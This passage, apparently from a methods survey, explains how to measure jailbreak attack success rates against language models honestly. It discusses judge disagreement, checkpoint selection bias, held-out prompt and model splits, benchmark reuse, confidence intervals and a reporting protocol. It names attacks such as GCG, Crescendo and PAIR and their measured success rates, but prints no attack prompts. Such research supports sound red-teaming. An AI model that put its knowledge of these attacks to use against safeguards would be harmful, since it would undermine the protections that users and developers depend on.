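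The drops are far larger in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark of attacks that spread a harmful request over a whole conversation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five such attacks on 159 HarmBench requests against four target models. They first computed each ASR with the kind of judge that the attack normally uses, then counted only the successes on which three judges agreed.

| Attack | Own judge | ASR on GPT-4o, own judge | ASR on GPT-4o, all three judges | Drop across the four models, in points |
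|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 5-point score | 74% | 65% | 5 to 9 |
| XTeaming | 5-point score | 88% | 73% | 11 to 19 |
| ActorBreaker | 5-point score | 65% | 43% | 9 to 23 |
| Chain of Attack | yes or no | 93% | 49% | 42 to 60 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | yes or no | 87% | 18% | 59 to 69 |

On Llama 3 8B, Foot-In-The-Door went from the highest ASR of the five to the lowest.

The three judges were the same model, GPT-4o, given three different instructions. The drops therefore can't come from differences in the models' reading ability, and much of the difference must come from what each instruction counts as a success. The 5-point judge was consistently the strictest, so attacks that already used it had less room for their ASRs to drop. This explains only part of the pattern. The two yes-or-no judges gave similar ASRs on most attacks, but on Foot-In-The-Door's outputs, the judge from Chain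 of Attack gave less than half the ASR of Foot-In-The-Door's own judge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge built for one attack can overfit to it. Selection could have the same effect, since an attack's own judge partly determines when the attack retries and stops, while the other two score only the final outputs.

The benchmark has no human labels either. A response that only one judge accepts may be a false positive or a real success that a stricter instruction excludes. GPT-4o could also label a useless answer a success under all three instructions because it sounds harmful.

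*A Coin Flip for Safety*, which had human labels for responses that StrongReject had flagged, tested directly whether agreement between judges predicts correctness. It measures agreement among a panel as

S = 1 + q · log₂ q + (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q),

where q is the share of judges that call the response harmful. S is 1 if the panel is unanimous and 0 if it splits evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split already brings S down to 0.19. Across the 100 requests, high agreement didn't reliably go with high accuracy, and on several requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

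The audit also published JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses on which at most one of its four judges matched the human label. To see whether these responses were hard in general, the team used three judges to select difficult responses and tested the fourth on them. Three of the four judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the others had got wrong. If the judges made independent mistakes and had no shared bias, their accuracy should have been about the same in both cases.

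A shared tendency to call responses harmful could account for much of this drop, however. If four judges ignored the response and called 80% of everything harmful at random, each would be right half the time on a balanced set. But the fourth would be right on only 21% of the responses that the other three got wrong, because nearly all of those would be harmless. The stress test therefore doesn't prove that the judges misread the same features of a text, since they may all just be too ready to call responses harmful. This matters to anyone thinking of enlarging a panel, because more judges can reduce the effect of random errors of this kind but not of a shared misreading.

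Which judge changed explains why these findings differ. Chouldechova's group replaced the selection judge with a near copy. The scaling study kept the scoring judge fixed. *MT-JailBench* changed the definition of success, and the ASR fell sharply for some attacks. A large drop under a second judge shows that the result depends on the choice of judge, but a small drop shows little unless the team knows that the two judges make different mistakes.

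It can find out by having people label some of the responses that the first judge accepted, then checking what share of the harmless ones the second judge also accepts. That share is the repeat rate from the example. Overall agreement between the judges is a poor substitute, because it comes mostly from refusals that any judge gets right. A candidate for second judge can also go through JudgeStressTest first, though a good result would only rule out the mistakes that those four judges shared.

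### Reading the selected outputs

People should read the outputs regardless of the judges' verdicts if the attack optimised a judge's score, because its successes are the responses most likely to exploit that judge. They should also do so if the model uses greedy decoding, since new responses can't help in that case. The same applies if the judges disagree widely or the claim depends on a handful of successes. A team that reports breaking a well-defended model on 3 of 100 requests has only three responses to read and should read them all.

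Manual review can also support an automated judge's result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sent unchanged requests repeatedly and got an ASR of 100% with a check for refusal phrases, 50% with a language model as judge, and about 42% by informal manual review. The language model's figure was fairly close to the human one, although similar totals can hide errors that cancel out. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses human reviewers alongside automated judges when it compares configurations of an attack. It reports that published ASRs couldn't always be reproduced, and gives the lack of a standard definition of success as one reason.

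Selection leaves few enough responses to check by hand. At a minute each, judging all 5,000 responses in the 100-prompt example would take about 83 hours, but only 52 prompts have an accepted response, and one person can read one for each in under an hour. Reading all 52 gives the precision for this run without sampling error.

With a larger benchmark the team can label a random sample of the accepted prompts. If n is the number of labels and q̂ the share that turn out to be real, the 95% margin of error is roughly

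1.96 · √(q̂(1 − q̂)/n).

The corrected ASR is the measured ASR times the precision, so its margin is smaller in proportion. For a measured ASR of 52% and a precision of 39%:

| Labelled prompts | Margin on precision, in points | Margin on corrected ASR, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±19 | ±10 |
| 50 | ±14 | ±7 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±5 |
| 400 | ±5 | ±2.5 |

About 100 labels are enough to distinguish a true ASR of 20% from one of 50%. Distinguishing two attacks whose ASRs differ by 5 points takes about 200 labels per attack, and more if the ASRs are higher or the gap is smaller. If every label is a real success, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. Up to about 3/n of the accepted prompts could still be false successes, or 10% after 30 labels.

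The labels should come from different prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to be judged correctly or incorrectly together. The formula for correlated judges applies here too. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels spread evenly over ten prompts give about as much information as 18 independent labels.

The reviewers' instructions and screening matter as well. In the audit, annotators saw the original request without the attack text, and the hired ones first had to pass a quiz of ten pre-labelled examples. Mixing in responses that the judge rejected, and hiding its verdicts, helps keep reviewers from expecting every response to be harmful. The rejected responses also give the team some information about successes the judge missed. Reviewers make mistakes too, and collecting more labels won't correct the resulting bias. If they mislabel 5% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless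 ones, a true precision of 10% will look like 14%.

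## Held-out prompts and the repeated use of a test set

An attack text may do better on the prompts used to choose it than on others, and fresh responses and a second judge can't remove that advantage. To measure how the attack does on other requests, the team needs a held-out set of test prompts that weren't used to build or choose the attack.

A universal attack needs three sets of prompts. The team optimises the attack on the first, compares its 500 checkpoints on the second, and runs the best one once on the third. Comparing the checkpoints on the first set would favour the text that fits those prompts most closely, which may not work best on others. Selection bias affects the chosen checkpoint's score on the second set but not on the third. If the team dislikes the third score, changes the attack and runs it on the third set again, that set has become another selection set.

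### How far off the winner's score can be

For one fixed attack text and n test prompts drawn independently from the same source, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

Pr[|measured ASR − true ASR| > ε] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

With K texts, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most K times as large. Setting 2K · exp(−2nε²) equal to d, the risk the team is willing to take, and solving for ε gives

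ε = √(ln(2K/d) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − d, all K measured ASRs are within ε of their true values, so the winner's is too. The true ASR here is the rate at which the judge would accept responses to new prompts, so the bound doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. The table gives ε for d = 0.05.

| Test prompts n | 1 text | 10 texts | 500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
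| 100 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 320 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

A team that reports the best of 500 checkpoints on the 100 prompts used to select it has to allow for an error of 22 percentage points at 95% confidence. For one checkpoint on 100 fresh prompts, the figure is 14 points. The bound ignores the direction of the error, which is usually upwards for the selected checkpoint but can go either way on fresh prompts. The bound is also cautious. At an ASR of 30%, the ordinary 95% margin for one checkpoint on 100 prompts is about 9 points, not 14.

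The checkpoints' errors don't have to be independent, but the team must have fixed all K texts before seeing any result on these n prompts. If it optimised the attack on the same prompts, K must include every text the search could have produced, which is almost any text. A text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, typical values for GCG on Llama 2, gives K = 32,000²⁰. With 100 prompts, ε is then 1.03, which is too large to rule out any success rate, and the team would need about 10,600 prompts to reduce it to 0.10. The 0.22 therefore applies only if the team optimised the attack on other prompts.

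### When every prompt has its own attack

A per-prompt attack runs a separate optimisation for each held-out prompt, so no checkpoint carries over from the earlier prompts. A held-out set can therefore test only the choices that all runs share: the number of steps, the stopping rule, the hyperparameters (settings such as how many changes to try at each step) and the judge's threshold.

Researchers can overfit these choices too. If a team tries 40 combinations of settings on the same 100 prompts and reports the best, the bound allows an error of 0.19. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the settings on development prompts and running the chosen combination once on the held-out prompts. Mazeika and colleagues also favour separate prompts because they want to know how well a method works without much manual adjustment, since a method tuned by hand for each behaviour is no longer automated.

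The team should not choose the judge threshold or the step budget by maximising ASR, even on separate prompts. A lower threshold never reduces the ASR, and neither does a larger step budget if success at any step counts. Testing on held-out prompts won't reveal a threshold that is too low, because it inflates the ASR there too. The team should instead set the threshold using human labels and the step budget according to the attacker's resources. Held-out prompts also can't show whether a particular checkpoint won through one lucky response, so the team needs fresh responses to check that.

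Texts optimised for one request can still work on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested more than 1,000 GCG texts for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for a single instruction, on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on at least 2% of them, or about 15 instructions. A team that searches such texts for the one that works on the most instructions has turned its per-prompt attack into a universal one, so it needs the three sets again.

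### Dividing a small benchmark

Splitting only 100 prompts into three sets leaves few in each. If the team optimises on 60, selects on 20 and reports on 20, a reported ASR of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reporting on 40 instead reduces the margin to 14 points.

A small selection set does less damage than a small final set. The team may pick a weaker checkpoint, but the final score will still be an unbiased estimate of that checkpoint's ASR. It therefore makes sense to put most prompts in the final set and to compare perhaps ten checkpoints instead of 500. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* divides its prompts this way. It uses about 15 prompts, generally one per hazard category, to choose each attack's configuration, and leaves those prompts out of the results. With one response per prompt and a true ASR of 30%, a score on 15 prompts has a standard error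 of 12 percentage points. The benchmark compares configurations across several models, which should reduce the noise somewhat, but this process will probably still miss the best configuration fairly often.

Cross-validation uses the prompts more fully. The team divides the 100 prompts into five groups of 20. In each of five rounds, it optimises on three groups, selects on the fourth and reports on the fifth, rotating them so that each group is used for reporting once. This produces 100 verdicts, one per prompt, and no prompt is used to test a text that it helped to optimise or select. The margin of error falls to roughly 9 points, although the rounds aren't fully independent because they share many of their optimisation prompts.

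This requires five optimisation runs. At Mazeika and colleagues' twenty minutes per request, optimising one text on 60 requests would take about 20 hours, and five rounds would take about 100. The result is also an average ASR over five different texts, so it describes the team's procedure, and any one of the texts may do better or worse than the average.

Two cases require much less work. If the team built its universal attack on other prompts, it can use cross-fitting with two halves of 50 prompts, which needs no new responses if it has already judged every checkpoint on all 100. In a per-prompt attack, each request's run is independent of the others, so the team can run every combination of settings on every prompt and split the stored results afterwards however it likes.

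All tuning has to happen inside the rounds. If a team tunes its settings on all 100 prompts and cross-validates only the final choice, every reporting group has already influenced that choice. Cawley and Talbot (2010) found in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that the effects of overfitting during selection were often as large as the differences between the learning algorithms being compared.

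More recent evidence is milder. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) compares validation scores from many tuning runs with performance on an outer test set. Overtuning occurs when the search settles on a setting that scores better than an earlier one on the validation data but does worse on new data. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning. This is reassuring about the settings people choose but not about the scores they report, because a good setting's validation score can still be too high.

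### The splits in HarmBench and JailbreakBench

HarmBench officially splits its 510 harmful behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. Mazeika and colleagues don't allow tuning an attack or defence on the test behaviours or on semantically identical ones. The validation set contains 40 standard behaviours, 20 that come with a context passage, 20 about copyright and 20 with images. Without the image behaviours, 80 remain for validation and 320 for testing. An attack developer could optimise on 50 of the 80, select on the other 30 and report on the 320 with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

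HarmBench also holds out a judge. Developers who need verdicts during the search may use their own classifier or a validation classifier that Mazeika's team trained from a different base model, on half of the fine-tuning data. It agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the test classifier. The team counted 51 errors by the first and 41 by the second, 26 of them shared, and concluded that the two were distinct enough. That seems generous. On the roughly 600 labelled examples, independent errors would have overlapped only three or four times, and the test classifier repeated half of the validation classifier's mistakes. (The numbers don't quite fit together, because 51 errors in 600 would mean 91.5% agreement.)

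JailbreakBench has a single set of 100 harmful behaviours. Chao and colleagues list five fields for each behaviour, including its category and source, but none assigns it to a development or test set. A developer who wants held-out prompts has to split the set or find development prompts elsewhere. The benchmark's safeguards concern the judge. Submitted attacks and defences may not use the benchmark's own judge, and the team reserves the right to inspect submissions by hand and flag those with many false positives.

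Recent papers use different parts of HarmBench. The attack papers *VERA* (2025) and *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describe it as 400 behaviours, which is the whole text part, including the 80 for validation. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) describes it as 159 behaviours, the same number *MT-JailBench* used. These are probably the standard behaviours in the test part, though by Mazeika's figures there should be 160. The two versions aren't interchangeable, because Mazeika's team found considerably higher ASRs on behaviours with a context passage and fairly low ones on copyright.

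*Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) states that its HarmBench ASR includes the behaviours used for calibration. For AdvBench, an older set of 520 requests, it calibrates the attack on 100 requests and again reports ASR on the full set. If the attack worked on half of the other 420 requests, success on all 100 calibration requests would raise the reported ASR from 50% to about 60%. This isn't necessarily unfair to the baselines, since the paper compares its results with those of GCG, which optimises on every request it attacks. But a reader who wants to know how well the calibrated attack works on new requests needs the ASR for the other 420.

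Beyer and colleagues find subsets of 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts in the literature. Many papers describe their selection criteria poorly or not at all, so nobody can check whether development and test prompts overlap. Beyer and colleagues propose that new benchmarks include a small predefined development part for quick experiments, with headline claims based on the full set. They admit that people might start to accept results on the development part as sufficient. The headline figure also needs to exclude the development prompts, or the overlap will inflate it.

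A subset of 150 prompts is too small to show a 5-point improvement, since 75 successes would give a 95% interval from 42% to 58%. Beyer's team lists the arguments for small sets, which are that attacks take a lot of compute and that 50 prompts have been enough to demonstrate a very strong attack.

### Near-duplicate prompts

Mazeika and colleagues count only 58 unique behaviours among AdvBench's 520 requests, or about nine versions of each. Suppose a team draws 100 requests at random to build its attack and reports results on the other 420. If all the behaviours are equally common, the 100 will include at least one version of about 50 of the 58. Most of the "held-out" requests are then rewordings of requests used to build the attack, so the final ASR mostly measures whether the attack still works when a request is reworded.

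Duplicates also reduce the test set's effective size. If results on versions of the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5, the 520 requests carry about as much information as 104 independent ones. Duplicates could also explain part of the transfer found in the study of GCG texts, which drew its 741 instructions from AdvBench and another set. A text that worked only on nine versions of its own request would succeed on 1.2% of the instructions if all nine were among them.

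The remedy is to group the prompts by behaviour and then assign whole groups to the sets. Mazeika's team found duplicates by automatic comparison and by reading. The same problem arises across benchmarks when one borrows behaviours from another. Of the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the 2023 competition that fed into it, so JailbreakBench isn't a fully held-out test of an attack developed on AdvBench or HarmBench.

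How much the test set should differ from the development set depends on the claim. HarmBench drew its validation behaviours from all categories in proportion, so its test set measures success on new behaviours of familiar kinds. A team that claims its attack works on any kind of harmful request should hold out entire categories. This is easy with JailbreakBench, which has ten categories of ten behaviours each.

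Leakage can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Beyer and colleagues show that a model trained to resist attacks on one dataset appears more robust when tested on the same or similar data. They recommend separate, predefined sets for training and evaluation, and new held-out prompts at regular intervals, such as quarterly.

### How a test set wears out

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. A public benchmark lacks this protection because its users see the results, change their attacks and test on it again.

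*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains why this is worse than testing many candidates at once. Candidates that are all designed beforehand can't depend on the test data, but if someone tests some candidates before designing the next, each result can influence the later designs.

With 20 versions of an attack, all fixed in advance, and 100 prompts, the bound gives an ε of 0.18. If the team instead designs each version after learning whether the previous one set a new record, the second version could be either of two, the third any of four, and the twentieth any of 524,288. That makes about a million candidates in total, and ε rises to 0.30. If the team sees the exact ASR each time, each test has up to 101 possible outcomes, and ε is 0.68. These are worst cases that a team with no wish to exploit the benchmark is unlikely to approach. With 10,000 prompts, ε in the new-record case would be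 0.03 instead of 0.30.

Two well-known proposals limit what each test reveals. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a score, the program compares the scores on the training and held-out data. If they are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply a similar idea to competition leaderboards by showing a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin.

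*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) tested leaderboards of this kind against a deliberate attempt to exploit them. When the leaderboard disclosed every score in full, overfitting was strong on data with shuffled outcomes, which had no real pattern to learn, but only moderate on real data. Similarly, the bias from choosing among checkpoints is greatest when all of them are equally good.

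Neither proposal would help much with today's jailbreak benchmarks. Anyone can download the HarmBench and JailbreakBench prompts and compute exact scores, so no program can limit the scores they see. An organisation with private prompts could use such a program, but with 100 prompts the program would probably have to add several points of noise to the scores to hide the effect of individual prompts.

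### Evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

In image classification, heavy reuse did less harm than people had feared. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs for ImageNet, a large set of labelled images that thousands of papers had used. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the ranking of models on the new images as remarkably consistent with their ranking on the original ones. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where many teams submit predictions for the same task. Scores on the public part of the test data predicted the ranking on the private part well.

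Scores can change even when the ranking is stable. Accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs was 11 to 14 points lower, which Recht's team attributed mainly to slightly harder images rather than to reuse of the test set. An attack's ASR is often read as an absolute rate, such as "this model can be broken on 36% of requests", and a stable ranking doesn't show that this rate would hold on new prompts.

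These reassuring results may not carry over to benchmarks of 100 to 400 prompts, for several reasons. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that machine learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 examples, and for a given number of candidates the bound is ten times as wide with 100. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that it is harder to overfit a test set with many classes. ImageNet competitions use 1,000 classes, while a jailbreak judge usually returns only success or failure. Finally, a team that optimises a universal attack on the benchmark's prompts is in effect training on the test set, which image researchers don't normally do.

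*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that similarity between models reduces the harm from reusing a test set, because a thousand models that make many of the same mistakes act like a much smaller number of candidates. Attacks that succeed on mostly the same prompts may be protected in the same way, as neighbouring checkpoints are.

JailbreakBench allows a small version of Recht's experiment, because Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of its behaviours themselves and reported ASRs separately for each source of behaviours. These are the results on Vicuna.

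| Attack | 55 new behaviours | 18 from AdvBench | 27 from HarmBench or its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 58% | 83% | 81% |
| GCG | 80% | 83% | 78% |
| Popular hand-written template | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Template with random search | 82% | 100% | 96% |

Three of the four attacks did worse on the new behaviours. Overfitting to the older sets could explain this, but it may not be the main reason. The hand-written template dates from March 2023, according to the benchmark's leaderboard, so it could not have been fitted to AdvBench, which came out that July. Its ASR was still 16 points lower on the new behaviours. Chao and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the mix of categories, and the template's result supports this explanation. As with ImageNet, the order of the attacks is roughly the same on old and new prompts, although 18 behaviours are enough to detect only large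 changes.

If two attacks differ by 40 points, reuse of the benchmark probably won't change which one ranks higher. A lead of 3 points on 100 prompts that researchers have been using for two years could easily be due to chance or overfitting. A better test would be to write several hundred new behaviours by HarmBench's original rules and rerun the published attacks on them. Universal texts would need only new responses and verdicts, while per-prompt attacks would also need new optimisation runs.

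### Held-out target models

Even a clean split of the prompts tests the attack on only one target model, so it doesn't show whether the text also works on others. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, built on the target model itself, from transfer attacks, built on a different one. In their definition, a jailbreaking method takes a model, a set of prompts and a judge as inputs, and each may or may not be the one used in the final evaluation. A team can therefore hold out any of the three.

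If the claim concerns a single model, a direct attack on that model is a fair test. If the team recommends its text as a general tool, it should choose the checkpoint on one group of models and report the ASR on another. A text can work reliably on the model it was built for and nowhere else, so a large drop on the second group doesn't prove that the original score was inflated. In Chao and colleagues' tests, GCG texts built on Vicuna had an ASR of 80% on Vicuna, 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. Chao and colleagues suspect that safety patches had lowered GCG's success on OpenAI's models, so results on commercial models may also depend on the date of the test.

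Models can be near-duplicates as well. Mazeika and colleagues found that ASRs were very similar within a model family and varied widely between families. Their transfer version of GCG optimises one text on two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Vicuna. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 would be a new model from a family already used, so success there would be little evidence that the text works on unrelated models. The number of held-out models also limits the conclusion, because testing five models on more prompts still gives a sample of only five models.

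*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* excludes models that helped create or tune its attacks from the models it scores, with one exception that its developers discovered after collecting the responses. One attack had used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts, and a compressed version of that model was among the targets. The developers kept both and disclosed the overlap, so readers can leave out that combination. A subtler dependence may remain, because the developers chose each attack's configuration by its ASR across the evaluated models. If those models included the ones in the final results, the final test used new prompts on models that had already been used to select the configurations.

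## Reporting attack results so that others can trust and compare them

Even a careful measurement is of little use to readers who don't know what the team measured. When Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed jailbreak papers, they often found the definition of ASR ambiguous and the code for computing it missing. They add that researchers can seldom fix an unfair comparison afterwards unless they logged their data in great detail. A team therefore has to decide much of what it will report before running the attack.

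### A protocol in six steps

1. State the attacker and the estimand. Chouldechova's group describes an attacker by what counts as a success, which requests the attacker cares about, and the conditions, such as access to the model's weights. One possible estimand is the chance that a single text, built with access to model A's weights, gets a harmful answer to a new request within 50 attempts.
2. Fix the selection rule. The team writes down how many checkpoints it will compare, on which prompts, and with which judge and threshold. It also decides what it will do if the winner fails its retest. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends publishing such decisions in advance so that nobody can reframe the question once the results are known.
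3. Run the attack and log every checkpoint and response, including the failures.
4. Apply the rule once. The winner's score on the selection prompts belongs in the paper, labelled as a selection score.
5. Freeze the winner and confirm it with new responses on held-out prompts. The scoring judge should have had no part in the search, and people should read some of the responses it accepts.
6. Report the confirmed result even if it is disappointing, along with K and the total budget.

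A per-prompt attack that counts success at any step doesn't select a best iteration, so its any-of-K ASR needs no retest. Human reading of the responses matters more in that case, because a judge error on any one of the K responses can produce a false success.

### What to log

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for jailbreak research, is a good example to follow for the log. At each step it stores the target model's responses, every judge's scores, the loss, the time taken, the number of arithmetic operations and the exact tokens the model received. It evaluates every step by default, so anyone with the file can apply a different selection rule and compute the new ASR.

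Storing the tokens is useful because some chat templates (the text that surrounds a user's message) insert the current date, so the same attack text can reach the model as a different input a month later. The responses are also worth storing, because someone who knows all the settings may still be unable to reproduce them. When a widely used library function generated greedy responses to several prompts of different lengths at once, only 19% matched the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the same prompts one at a time. The toolbox's own function raised this to 71%.

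The toolbox counts the compute used to find an attack text separately from the compute used to sample responses to it. GCG uses nearly all its compute on the search and Best-of-N nearly all on sampling, and a single total would hide this difference. However, the published list of fields has an entry for the operations used in the search but none for those used in sampling, so readers have to work out the latter from the stored responses. Teams should also add fields for the step they selected and the responses that influenced that choice, since the list has neither.

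All this takes little space. At roughly four characters per token, 50,000 responses of 500 tokens fill about 100 megabytes.

### A results table for an invented attack

Suppose a team optimises a universal attack on model A for 500 steps, using 50 prompts. The team compares ten checkpoints on 30 other prompts, with ten responses per prompt, and selects the checkpoint with the highest score. Judge 1 accepts 38% of that checkpoint's responses.

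The team then freezes the text and tests it on 320 held-out prompts, collecting 50 responses per prompt from model A and 50 from model B, which belongs to another family. It also sends each bare request to both models 50 times. Judge 2 scores all 64,000 responses. People read every accepted first response. For the any-of-50 result, they take up to 100 accepted prompts per column and read up to five accepted responses for each. A prompt counts as truly broken if any of those responses is harmful.

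| | Attack, model A | Bare request, model A | Attack, model B | Bare request, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search budget | 500 steps on 50 prompts | none | same text as for A | none |
| Selection judge | Judge 1 | none | Judge 1 | none |
| Scoring judge | Judge 2 | Judge 2 | Judge 2 | Judge 2 |
| One-shot ASR | 25% (20–30) | 3% (2–6) | 8% (5–12) | 2% (1–4) |
| Any-of-10 ASR | 42% (36–47) | 14% (11–19) | 18% (14–23) | 11% (8–15) |
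| Any-of-50 ASR | 54% (49–60) | 30% (25–35) | 28% (23–33) | 25% (20–30) |
| Precision, one-shot | 94% | 82% | 85% | 83% |
| Precision, any-of-50 | 72% | 52% | 51% | 55% |
| Any-of-50 ASR times precision | 39% (33–45) | 16% (12–20) | 14% (11–19) | 14% (10–18) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. On model A the attack clearly beats the bare request, and the advantage remains after correcting for judge errors. On model B the text helps an attacker who gets one attempt, but someone with 50 attempts does just as well without it. Reporting only the any-of-50 ASRs of 54% and 28% would hide this.

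The selected text scored 38% on the selection prompts and 25% on the held-out ones. Selection bias probably explains part of the difference, but Judge 1 may also be more lenient than Judge 2, or the 30 selection prompts may be easier. The team could check whether Judge 1 is more lenient by having Judge 2 score the stored selection responses.

Each column needs its own precision. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy depends on the combination of attack and target model. If the team had applied the attack's precision of 72% to the bare requests on model A, the corrected ASR would have been 22% instead of 16%.

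A curve needs at least three values of K. *SALSA* (2026), which trains a generator of attack texts, reports five in a test on Llama 2 13B, with an ASR of 5% for one sample, 48% for 15, 73% for 25, 84% for 50 and 96% for 100. If each sample had a 5% chance of success on every prompt, the last four figures would be 54%, 72%, 92% and 99%, which is fairly close to the reported results. The prompts therefore seem to differ less in difficulty here than in the experiments with repeated bare requests.

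### Confidence intervals

The intervals for the uncorrected ASRs are Clopper-Pearson intervals. The lower limit is the true rate at which the team would have a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many successes as it did, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of seeing at most that many. Beyer and colleagues give a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.417 to 0.583 for 75 successes in 150 prompts. These intervals are often a little wider than necessary.

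*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0 or 1, where the usual formula of the rate plus or minus two standard errors fails. Clopper-Pearson intervals also work there, and the choice between the two matters much less than the choice of what to count as a trial. In the table, each prompt is one trial, so n is 320. Treating the 16,000 responses in a column as independent trials would make the intervals far too narrow.

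Two attacks tested on the same prompts can have overlapping intervals and still clearly differ. Suppose that, out of 320 prompts, one attack succeeds on 30 where the other fails, and fails on 12 where the other succeeds. Their ASRs differ by less than 6 percentage points. But if the attacks were equally good, those 42 prompts would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen only about 1% of the time.

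*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks authors to say which kinds of randomness an interval covers. The intervals for the uncorrected ASRs cover the draw of prompts and responses but not the search, which could have produced a better or worse text with another random seed. A team that makes a claim about its method, not just about one text, should repeat the whole attack several times.

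They don't cover the judge's errors either. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests, estimating the automated scores from a figure. By an automated judge, o1 answered safely in 87.5% of cases and Claude in 78.9%, a difference that chance would produce only about 0.4% of the time. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, which could easily be chance. The judge had underestimated Claude's safety by more than it underestimated o1's. (The original study also had larger internal tests, and Beyer's team considers its overall findings sound.)

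*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for an ASR corrected with the judge's true- and false-positive rates. The interval accounts for the uncertainty from estimating those rates on a limited set of labels. The paper also proposes a way to split the labelling between positive and negative examples to shorten the interval.

### A bootstrap that repeats the selection

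An ordinary confidence interval is wrong for a checkpoint that the team chose using the same prompts it is scored on. For the 36 successes in 100 at step 317, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 27% to 46%. This excludes a true ASR of 25%, even though the best of 500 checkpoints that each have a true ASR of 25% could easily score 36%.

A bootstrap can account for the selection. The team draws 100 prompts at random from its 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37 don't appear at all. It recomputes the ASRs of all 500 checkpoints on this resample and picks the checkpoint with the highest. Then it scores that checkpoint on the 37 or so prompts that the draw missed. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the average of these scores estimates how well the selection procedure does on new prompts. The middle 95% of the scores gives a rough interval, which is somewhat too wide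 because each score comes from so few prompts.

The team has to choose the step again in every resample. If it keeps step 317 throughout, the average will be about 36% and will still include the selection bias.

The method requires no new responses if the team has judged every checkpoint on every prompt. But if the team also optimised the attack on those 100 prompts, it would have to repeat the optimisation in every resample. Running GCG 1,000 times for one confidence interval is impractical, so such a team needs held-out prompts.

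### What zero successes permit one to say

Developers of a defence may find that an attack never succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Kaur calculates that if an attack succeeds on none of AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper limit on its success rate is 0.57%, or about one request in 174. The developers can say with 95% confidence that the rate on such requests is no higher than that, but they can't rule out that the attack sometimes works.

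The 0.57% limit assumes that the 520 prompts are independent, but AdvBench has only 58 unique behaviours by Mazeika and colleagues' count. If all versions of a behaviour succeed or fail together, n is 58 and the limit rises to 5%. The limit also applies only to successes that the judge would accept. If the judge misses 36% of real successes, as the HarmBench classifier did with story-style answers, the 0.57% limit becomes about 0.9%.

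Reports don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The developers sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. If an attacker adapts each message to the previous answer, the whole campaign is one trial. By the same reasoning, 500 failed checkpoints from one GCG run on one prompt are one failed trial.

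A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety if it would have failed against a vulnerable model too. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, a model known to be vulnerable, to check that the attack works. Suppose the attack succeeds in 90% of campaigns against vulnerable models and 10% against acceptably safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with a vulnerable one. If the attack also succeeds in 85% of campaigns against safe models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely. These rates are illustrative, and the rate against safe models is hard to measure because someone first has to establish that a model is safe.

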